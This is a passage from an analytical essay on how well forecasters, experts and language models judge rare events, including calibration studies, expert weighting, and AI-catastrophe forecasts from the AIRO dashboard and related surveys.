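This forecaster is well calibrated at 40% and overconfident at 70% and 90%. The top row provides very little information, because a run of 50 forecasts with no events would occur 61% of the time if the true chance of each event were exactly 1%, and 95% of the time if it were 0.1%.

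A common calibration score is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happened, weighted by the number of forecasts. The score here is 0.0039, and the 1% row contributes less than half a percent of it.

Since 104 of the 300 events happened, someone who said 35% every time would be almost perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about them. A useful forecaster also needs resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

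### Feedback on general knowledge

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. People improved a lot, but nearly all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants had used probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

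Between three months and a year later, 15 of the trained people took another test, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) describe in *How well do probability experts assess probabilities?* Each of the 500 questions had two possible answers, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people. Participants chose one and gave a probability from 50% to 100% that they were right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tested 12 untrained people and eight researchers and assistants, themselves included, who knew the literature on overconfidence.

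| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Average confidence minus share correct | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Calibration score (lower is better) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those that were correct | 85% | 96% | 97% |

The last two rows are the closest this experiment comes to rare events. Someone who is 100% sure of one answer gives the other a probability of zero. When untrained people did this, the other answer was right 15% of the time. Training cut that to 4%, which is still far from zero.

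The researchers knew that people are usually overconfident, so they overcorrected and were no better calibrated than the untrained group. *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics's 1983 final report to its funder, the US Navy, calls this a technical correction, because the researchers had changed their numbers more than their thinking. A similar correction could badly distort probabilities near zero. Subtracting three percentage points from one's confidence hardly matters at 60%, but subtracting them from a 99.9% chance of no disaster raises the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 3.1%, about thirtyfold.

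Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also warn that the trained group may have been lucky, because the test happened to be about as hard as the training. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Ideally, as questions get easier, a person's average confidence would rise as much as their share of correct answers. The trained group's confidence rose only 30% as much, compared with 37% for the untrained group and 60% for the researchers. Training had shifted people's general level of confidence without making them better at telling hard questions from easy ones.

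The Perceptronics report found that warnings about overconfidence and longer instructions made no difference, while personal feedback helped both laboratory subjects and working weather forecasters. In three experiments it describes, people predicted the next month's elections and sports results, and their confidence followed almost the same pattern as on general-knowledge questions of equal difficulty. This is some reason to think that practice on factual questions can help with forecasts.

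### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament among five university teams. The Good Judgment Project won by recruiting thousands of volunteers and experimenting on them. It randomly assigned some to a short online course that taught them to look for comparison classes (similar past cases that supply a base rate), to average estimates from models, polls and experts, to extrapolate trends, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence.

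Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, compared trained and untrained forecasters in each year, leaving out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer. Their Brier scores add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so they run from 0 to 2. Someone who says 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50, twice what they would score under the version used above for forecasting platforms.

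| Tournament year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% | 0.6 |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% | 0.3 |

The last column divides the gap between the groups by the spread among individual forecasters, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions each person chose. By the usual standards of psychology these are small to medium effects, which is impressive for less than an hour of training. In absolute terms they are modest. In the final year, the difference was like always assigning a probability of 58% instead of 56% to the right answer on yes-or-no questions.

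Working in teams helped more than training. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report on the first two years, in which 199 questions closed. In the second year, during the first week of a question, untrained people scored 0.46 alone and 0.38 in teams, while trained people working alone scored 0.42. Superforecasters, the best 2% from the first year, whom the project grouped into elite teams, scored 0.25.

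Chang and colleagues tried to find out which lessons mattered. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used. Their average score was 0.17 when they ticked "comparison classes" and 0.37 when they ticked nothing. This is only a correlation, since people may use comparison classes more often on questions with a clear record, which are easier. When they ticked "wildcards, accidents, and black swans", the lesson closest to AI disasters, their average score was 0.40.

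The tournament was not built to test very small probabilities. Forecasters could enter anything from 0% to 100%, but the questions came from intelligence agencies, and were about matters in real doubt, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The scores also suggest that few of the events had chances near 1%. A forecaster who gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0002. If a third of the first year's questions had been like that, the untrained group's average of 0.42 would imply an average of 0.63 on the rest, which is worse than saying 50% to every yes-or-no question. (The estimate is rough, because questions with more than two answers can produce higher scores.)

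*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, by Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, has the same limit. In the study, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football. Under half an hour of training modestly improved their calibration and accuracy, but football games seldom have 1-in-1,000 outcomes worth forecasting.

### Weighting experts by their test scores

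Some analysts prefer to test experts and give more weight to those who do well. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known version, the classical model, and described it in a 1991 book. Along with the questions of interest, the experts answer test questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each quantity, an expert usually gives the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

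The calibration score measures how far an expert's results are from those shares. Let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of true answers that fell into the four ranges, and p₁ to p₄ the expected shares. For N test questions, the analyst computes

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds D. Roughly, it is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

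An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so the model adds an information score. It is higher when an expert's probability is more concentrated than an even spread over a range that covers everyone's answers. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight and drops anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff. Here are three invented experts with 20 test questions each, and a cutoff of 0.05:

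| Expert | Truths in each range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 67% |
| Vague | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 33% |
| Overconfident | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0% |

The overconfident expert's 90% ranges contained the true value 60% of the time, about as often as the nuclear panel's did in one part of its practice session.

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, compare the classical model with SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework) and IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). In all three, experts first answer privately. In the classical model, they never see one another's estimates, which the analyst combines. In SHELF, they discuss their answers and then try to agree on one distribution for the group. In IDEA, they also discuss their answers, but each expert then gives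 a second private answer, and the analyst averages these second answers with equal or performance-based weights. Experts in IDEA studies tended to stay close to their first answers unless they heard a good reason to move.

Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to show which of the three is best. SHELF is particularly hard to check because the group agrees on one answer, which leaves no individual final answers to recombine. One study with only three experts found that their agreed distribution was better than any of their separate first answers.

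### What the weights gain on new questions

Hanea and colleagues cite an analysis of 322 experts in 63 professional studies and conclude that performance weights usually give better calibrated and more informative results than a plain average. But the comparison unfairly favors the weights if the analyst grades them on the same questions used to set them. The true answers to the questions of interest are rarely known in time, so researchers split the test questions, set the weights with one part and grade the result on the other.

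Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke published the largest analysis of this kind in 2017, covering 33 studies. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in all but one study when Colson and Cooke set and tested the weights on the same questions, and in 26 when they set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. The score was calibration multiplied by information. Forecasts with performance weights were about twice as informative as those with equal weights, but their calibration score on new questions was only about 75% as high.

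This trade-off suits someone who wants a usable estimate of a volcano's next eruption better than someone who worries about the far end of the distribution. When the expected count is near zero, a more informative forecast usually gives less probability to "one or more". The decision analyst Robert Clemen had already questioned in 2008 whether performance weights would beat a plain average on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Others object that test questions take time to write, burden the experts, and may not resemble the questions of interest. Hanea and colleagues agree that the resemblance matters, and say that test questions should have the same format as the real ones and require the same kind of thinking.

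This condition is very hard to meet for counts of AI disasters. Suppose a test question asks how many airliners crashed in some country last year, and the answer is zero. An expert who gives 0, 0 and 0 for the three quantiles has put all three boundaries exactly on the true value, so the analyst cannot assign it to any of the four ranges used for the calibration score. Asking for a yearly rate, as the nuclear study did, would avoid this, but nobody knows the true rate of an event that has never happened, so the analyst could not score the answer.

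Questions about familiar quantities avoid both problems, but they test a different skill from forecasting rare incidents. An expert can learn to give sensible ranges for the number of chips sold last year by remembering similar figures and allowing for a few surprises. Telling a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance depends on imagining how something new could go wrong and judging how many safeguards would have to fail. Calibration training transferred poorly between tasks in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, which is a reason to expect little connection between these two skills.

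An analyst could write yes-or-no test questions about rare events, such as whether a given dam failed in a given year, but would need a great many of them.

### Three hundred events for one percent

Suppose a forecaster gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each, and none of them happens. If 1% were right, the probability of this would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the record barely excludes a true rate of 1% by the usual 5% standard. This is the rule of 3/T from the pipe-break estimates, with events in place of reactor-years. The last column assumes 125 questions a year, the middle of the Good Judgment Project's range, all about events of this probability.

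| Stated probability | Events needed to exclude it, if none happens | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 months |
| 1% | 299 | 2.4 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 24 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 240 years |

Even these numbers are optimistic. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 300 events will happen, and then the record won't exclude 1%. Related events also provide less evidence. If the 300 events came in groups of ten that always happened or failed to happen together, there would be only 30 independent trials, and even if a forecast of 1% were exactly right, there would be a 74% chance that none of the events happened.

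More forecasters don't help either. If a thousand people each forecast the same 20 rare events, the researcher still has only 20 outcomes.

It is easier to catch a forecaster whose probabilities are far too low. Suppose someone gives each of 300 events a 0.1% chance when the true chance is 1%. There is an 80% chance that two or more of the events will happen, but that chance would be less than 4% if the forecaster were right. A few hundred rare events could therefore expose underestimation, the error that matters most to a safety planner. The events would have to come from many fields, though, and good results on dams and airliners would not show how well the person judges AI.

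### How the extinction tournament's forecasters did

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose public survey produced the 5% and 1 in 15 million estimates for extinction, also included short-range questions. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most accurate of these groups beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

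The two groups differed on AI, and both were too slow. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the maths olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
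| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

One surprise at 2.3% is weak evidence of poor calibration, because a well-calibrated person who gives that probability to 20 unrelated events has a 37% chance of seeing at least one happen. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 under the experts'. They aren't independent, because faster progress in AI would raise every score at once, so the joint chance could be as high as 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Both groups seem to have made one large mistake about the speed of AI progress, which affected all four forecasts.

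The next batch of questions will resolve in 2030 and includes some with small forecast probabilities. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If it happens, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If it doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one. About 26 unrelated questions with the same forecasts would all have to resolve "no" to favour the superforecasters by nine to one.

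The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose views of long-range risk to trust, but it found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their long-range views. So few questions had resolved, and accuracy varied so little, that the Institute would probably have missed a weak connection.

### Whether past frequencies help with AI

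The Good Judgment Project's training pulls forecasts towards what has usually happened. There are good reasons to want this in forecasts of AI disasters. In the extinction tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Forecasters also overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A comparison class also gives people a starting point other than the numbers on the questionnaire.

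The opposite case is based on the pace of AI progress since 2024. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores 18 months of forecasts and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, also reports underestimating it. In 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The actual score was 94% by September 2026. Todd also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and Todd now calls that estimate "woefully off".

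Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last or fall back to the older average. Many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. A forecaster trained to respect long-run averages would have made the same compromise or a worse one. However, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

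Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to such training and then scored their forecasts about AI, so the superforecasters' mistakes can't be blamed on it, especially since they also knew less about AI than the experts did. It may be more useful to ask which pattern in past data the training teaches people to rely on. Extending the trend predicted test scores much better than assuming no change, which did poorly, though both methods use past frequencies.

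For disasters, the choice between them can matter more than any improvement from training. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI Incident Database's yearly total either stays at its 2025 level of 362 or keeps growing by 55% a year, and that one incident in 10,000 becomes a disaster:

| Assumption | Incidents, 2026 to 2030 | Expected disasters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 number every year | 1,810 | 0.18 | 17% |
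| Growth of 55% a year | 8,107 | 0.81 | 56% |

Some of the growth comes from better reporting, which would make the second row too high. The share of incidents that become disasters is even less certain. On a strict reading, none of the 1,600 entries that MIT's tracker classified was a disaster, so by the rule of three the share could be as high as about 1 in 530. At that share, the rising trend would mean 15 disasters by the end of 2030.

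## Asking language models: the AIRO dashboard

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the LEAP panel, launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which publishes weekly forecasts by four large language models. At launch, the models' median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. A few months earlier, the LEAP experts had answered a similar question with 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Language models don't get tired, so a researcher can ask them far more questions than any panel. But they can copy published estimates, and the wording of a question still affects their answers.

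### Four models and one median

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has each model run its own web searches, read the sources it finds, and submit probabilities with a short rationale. The institute uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, and allows only one model per family. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) lists the first four as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

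For 2050, the four answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four answers is the average of the middle two, so those two add up to 12%. Neither can be above 7.5%, so both are at least 4.5%. Three of the models therefore roughly agree, and Opus 5 is the exception. The mean of all four is 5.25%, so using the mean instead of the median makes little difference here.

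The choice of models could matter more. Suppose the middle two answers are 5.5% and 6.5%, and a new model that answers 2% replaces the one at 6.5%. The median would fall to 3.75%, even though the risk had not changed. Running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks would show how much of a change in the median came from the switch.

### Reading the grid as a distribution

The institute asks about periods ranging from six months to the rest of the century. Besides catastrophes, the questions cover the total harm from AI-related incidents, including human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks and misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions). One of several severity thresholds for these questions is 100,000 deaths or the equivalent in illness or economic damage. The institute sets the economic equivalent at $220 billion, or $2.2 million per death. LEAP's threshold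 of 50 deaths or $100 billion implies $2 billion per death, and the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe, a million deaths or $100 billion, implies $100,000.

A grid of thresholds and dates contains two kinds of distribution. The numbers here are invented:

| Total harm equivalent to at least | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 10% | 40% | 90% |
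| 100,000 deaths | 1% | 8% | 40% |
| 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 1% | 10% |

Subtracting down the 2030 column gives the severity distribution, with a 60% chance of harm below the lowest threshold, 32% between the first two, 7% between the last two, and 1% above the highest. Subtracting along the middle row gives the timing, with a 1% chance that the total passes 100,000 deaths by the end of 2027, a 7% chance that it does so in the next three years, and a 32% chance in the 20 years after that.

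As with any nested thresholds, answers in the wrong order are easy to spot here, and the same check works across dates. Older language models often failed simple consistency tests. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes gave an event and its opposite probabilities that did not add up to 100%. If each model's answers are in the right order, the medians will be too.

The grid does not provide a count forecast, though, because a total of 100,000 deaths could come from one disaster or from a thousand incidents with a hundred deaths each. To get the models' forecasts of the number of disasters, the institute would need to ask separately about a first and a second event, as with the LEAP panel.

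The published launch figures for catastrophes can be split by period in the same way. The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause, and the median answers were 0.04% within 12 months, 1.1% by 2030, 8.5% by 2050 and 19% by 2100. Subtracting the AI figures leaves the chance from all other causes:

| Period | AI, whole period | AI, per year | Other causes, whole period | Other causes, per year |
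|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Then to the end of 2030 | 0.46% | 0.14% | 0.60% | 0.18% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 5.5% | 0.28% | 1.9% | 0.09% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 6.3% | 0.13% | 4.2% | 0.08% |

The early rise in the AI column makes sense if AI systems are becoming more powerful. It is less clear why the yearly risk from other causes, such as nuclear war or a natural pandemic, should rise sixfold in September 2027 and then halve after 2030. Part of the explanation may be that the yearly figures are differences between medians, which can come from different models. Some catastrophes in which AI plays only a supporting role may also fall under "other causes". But the length of the period may have influenced the answers too. A question about the next 12 months may lead a model to check whether anything looks imminent, while a question about 2030 may lead it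 to use published estimates for longer periods. The institute reports each model's forecasts separately, so anyone can repeat the calculation for a single model to see whether the jump remains.

### More questions and no memory of the last one

A language model can answer useful sets of questions that would tire people out, such as those about all 45 pairs of treaty candidates. It can also answer each question in a new session with no record of its previous answers, so its first answer cannot anchor its second, as long as the researcher keeps the first out of its search results.

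We could use language models to run the two-by-two experiment on scales and examples that is still missing for the extinction survey. Four versions, four models and 20 runs of each combination would take 320 calls. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, made 3,330 calls in a day. The experiment would show how the format affects language models' answers, but not people's.

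Rounding to whole percents should also matter less, since the models evidently can answer 0.01%. They may still round to one digit, so an answer of 0.01% could stand for anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. That threefold range is small compared with the errors that rounding to whole percents causes for rare events.

### Ten percent from 241 models

Kauk's study suggests that language models tend to repeat what people have already published. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers one question, without web access. The question, copied word for word from the 2023 survey of AI researchers described earlier, was about the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The models had to answer with a probability between 0 and 1, using as many decimal places as they needed.

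| | AI researchers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The models agreed with one another far more than the researchers did, and newer models agreed more closely than older ones. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgments, and may be an average of what people have written, shaped by how companies train their models. Agreement among four such models on a forecast is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among four experts who worked separately.

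AIRO's models can also find more recent estimates by searching the web. Suppose a model's own research points to a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2050, and it then finds that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction in the next few decades at 25%. If the model gives his figure a quarter of the weight, it will answer 7% using a plain average, or 2.2% if it averages the logarithms. If it had found the LEAP experts' 2% instead, it would have stayed close to 1% with either method. At least three of AIRO's four models answered well above 2%, so they did not simply copy the LEAP figure, if they found it at all.

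The models may also find AIRO's earlier forecasts, which would pull them towards last week's answer, as the Delphi study's pre-filled forms pulled experts towards their answers from the previous round. In a weekly survey, this would delay changes more than prevent them. If the models' belief jumped from 6% to 12% and each forecast gave the previous one a quarter of the weight, the next two forecasts would be 10.5% and 11.6%. The institute could measure both kinds of anchoring by blocking published risk estimates from half of the runs.

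Random variation is another problem for a weekly chart. Kauk ran every query five times, and the reliability figures imply that a model's answer typically varied by about four percentage points between runs. Averaging the five runs removed most of this noise. If AIRO's models varied as much, a change in the median from 6% to 5% between two single runs would mean very little.

### Wording, quantiles and growth that stops

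Kauk used only one English prompt, so the study cannot show how much wording matters. Wording did affect forecasts in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), where models given the same news articles forecast worse when the prompt asked them to tell a story about the future than when it asked for a prediction directly. Newer models may be more consistent. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2026) found that the leading models of 2026 behaved more consistently across conditions than older ones, though the study measured attitudes to risk, not forecasts.

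The answer format can reverse the ranking of models. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) asked up to 30 language models for five quantiles of quantities that were growing and might stop growing. The quantities came from a computer strategy game, simulated epidemics and historical counts of measles cases. The table shows the correlation between a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and its accuracy. A positive number means more capable models forecast better.

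| What the models forecast | Format | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy game, near future | Quantiles | +0.67 |
| Strategy game, distant future | Quantiles | −0.42 |
| Strategy game | Yes-or-no questions | +0.45 |
| Simulated epidemic that grows exponentially, then declines | Quantiles | −0.62 |
| Series that grows in a straight line, then drops | Quantiles | +0.61 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | Quantiles | +0.64 |
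| Measles, 16 weeks ahead | Quantiles | −0.42 |

The more capable models detected accelerating growth and extended it further, which raised their 90% quantiles. When the growth stopped, those quantiles were far too high. In a forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 identified currency reform as a possible end to the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its median was about seven million times too high.

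The recorded number of AI incidents is also growing, but that growth may stop. At its latest pace, the AI Incident Database's yearly total would grow from 362 in 2025 to about 3,240 in 2030. Under the usual scoring formula, the penalty for a 90th-percentile forecast that turns out too high is a tenth of the overshoot. If the total were still 362 in 2030, a model that had answered 3,240 would lose 288 points, and one that had answered 600 would lose 24. The penalty on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the total will pass 500, has a fixed maximum.

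AIRO asks for the probability of passing fixed thresholds, so this error would lead models to put too much probability on the worst harms. The institute also selects the models that score highest on the same index, but every model in Merrill and colleagues' study scored 155 or less, well below today's best. Better prompts may help. When Merrill and colleagues told the models which country's Covid cases they were forecasting, the correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39. Similar information about hyperinflation made no difference, nor did a general warning that the trend might not continue.

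With AI progress, however, forecasters have more often erred by extrapolating too little. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, that year. AI had solved one by November. Whether a bold extrapolation is a mistake therefore depends on whether the growth stops, and a forecast of AI disasters depends on the growth of both AI and safeguards.

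### Parity with superforecasters

The main argument for trusting AIRO is that language models now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench, which takes some questions from data series such as share prices and others from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above them on market questions.

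Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, objected to the announcement. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compared improving AI systems with a July 2024 snapshot of superforecasters who mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The institute agrees that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn of 2026.

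A second objection concerns the market questions, for which ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated that, by 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none had beaten it by a statistically significant margin after allowing for the number of tests. This makes the test a poor guide to AIRO, whose models have no liquid market to copy when they forecast a catastrophe in 2050.

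A newer comparison with human forecasters, from Metaculus, supports the institute's broader claim. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap well within the range of chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. The bots are usually built for forecasting, whereas AIRO uses general models with research tools. Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialized ones.

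These tests don't show how well a model can forecast a rare catastrophe decades away. A new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after entering, so its first ranking depends on events in that period. AIRO's forecasts are as hard to check as any panel's forecasts of rare events, because a few years without a catastrophe would barely distinguish a 0.47% chance from a 5% one.

Corrections that work well on ordinary questions can also go wrong for forecasts near zero. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench partly by statistically correcting its models' biases, though it did not match the consensus of prediction markets. A common correction for forecasts that are too close to 50% multiplies the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a constant. With a constant of 1.5, a forecast of 60% becomes 65%, but a forecast of 1% becomes 0.1%.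 Testing the constant on elections and share prices would give little evidence that the change from 1% to 0.1% was an improvement.

AIRO also asks its models how the risk depends on AI progress. When each model assumed that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in six months would be at the 75% mark of its own forecast, its estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a median factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. According to Alexander, the institute found about a year earlier that the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions like this than on ordinary ones. Some mistakes can be caught before 2030, because a model's conditional forecasts must average out to its unconditional one. If faster progress raises the risk, slower progress has to lower it. The models' median forecast for the top score on 10 March 2027 was 176, which will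 be one of the first AIRO forecasts that can be checked.
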